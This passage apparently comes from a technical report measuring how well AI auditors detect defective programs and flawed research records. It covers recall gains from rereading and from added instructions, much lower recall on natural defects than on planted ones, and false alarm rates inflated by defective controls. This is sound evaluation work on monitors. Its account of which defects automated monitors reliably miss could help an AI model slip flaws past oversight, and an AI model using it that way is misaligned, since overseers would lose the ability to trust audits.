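| Eight, GPT-5.6 Terra with one added instruction | 60.9% | 36.7% |

Eight readings caught about 30% of the defective programs. They would have caught about 60% if every defective program had the same 10.7% chance of being flagged at each reading, independent of the other readings. They caught fewer because some defects were much easier to notice than others, so the readings kept flagging the same ones. The eighth reading still added 1.9 points to recall, so recall had not reached its limit.

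Adding an instruction to look for what the visible tests didn't cover raised the auditor's recall more than pooling three model families did, at almost the same false alarm rate. One of those families gave nearly the same verdict on all eight readings, so they were little more informative than a single reading.

The three families together never flagged 57 of the 110 defective programs. Those defects could still be detectable, since a defect with a 5% chance of detection per reading would escape twenty readings 36% of the time. After forty readings by six families, some with the added instruction, 32 programs remained unflagged. Two model raters also judged that in 44 of the 57 cases, the task description didn't determine what behavior the hidden tests required, so an auditor is not at fault for all of those misses.

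Recall was much higher on planted defects than on natural ones. With eight readings, the auditor flagged 90 of the 92 programs with planted defects and 33 of the 110 programs with natural defects. A team that took 90/92 as the auditor's recall would have estimated from those 33 flags that there were about 34 natural defects, instead of 110. The planted and natural defects came from different programming problems, which may explain part of the gap, but high recall on planted defects is not enough to justify trusting a clean result.

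This suggests that rereading a long record will find more faults, but fewer new ones each time, and that false alarms will add up over readings as they do over chunks. A team would probably gain more by changing something between readings, such as the instructions, the model or where it splits the record.

Dong's programs were too short to show how much rereading would help with long logs. An auditor that misses the warning in run 22 because the log is long might notice it on another reading, so rereading could help more than it did with short code. But if chunking always puts the two seeds of fault B in different chunks, and no reader reports them, eight identical readings will all miss the leak.

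### Sound records that were not sound

A measured false alarm rate is accurate only if the controls are free of defects. In Dong's test on packages of scientific results, the auditor flagged 12 of the 74 supposedly clean packages, and 8 of those flags were correct. In most of the 8, a report stated that the program had run on the inputs in a particular file, when the inputs were actually written into the command that called it. Counting all 12 flags as false alarms gives a rate of 16%, but excluding the 8 defective packages lowers it to 6% (4 of 66).

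The auditor had already objected to another defect during a pilot. No file in the packages carried out the run that the report described. Dong added the missing script, discarded the pilot readings and started again.

Real research records are likely to be worse controls than these small packages, because nobody has checked every step. In the collection behind TELBench, more than a third of the successful runs contained errors. Someone therefore has to read every flag on a control before counting it as a false alarm. Reviewers may disagree about some flags, as annotators do about where failed runs went wrong. If a flag is correct, the team should repair the fault in the control and in every planted copy made from it. Otherwise the auditor could flag the original fault in a planted copy and get credit for finding the planted one.
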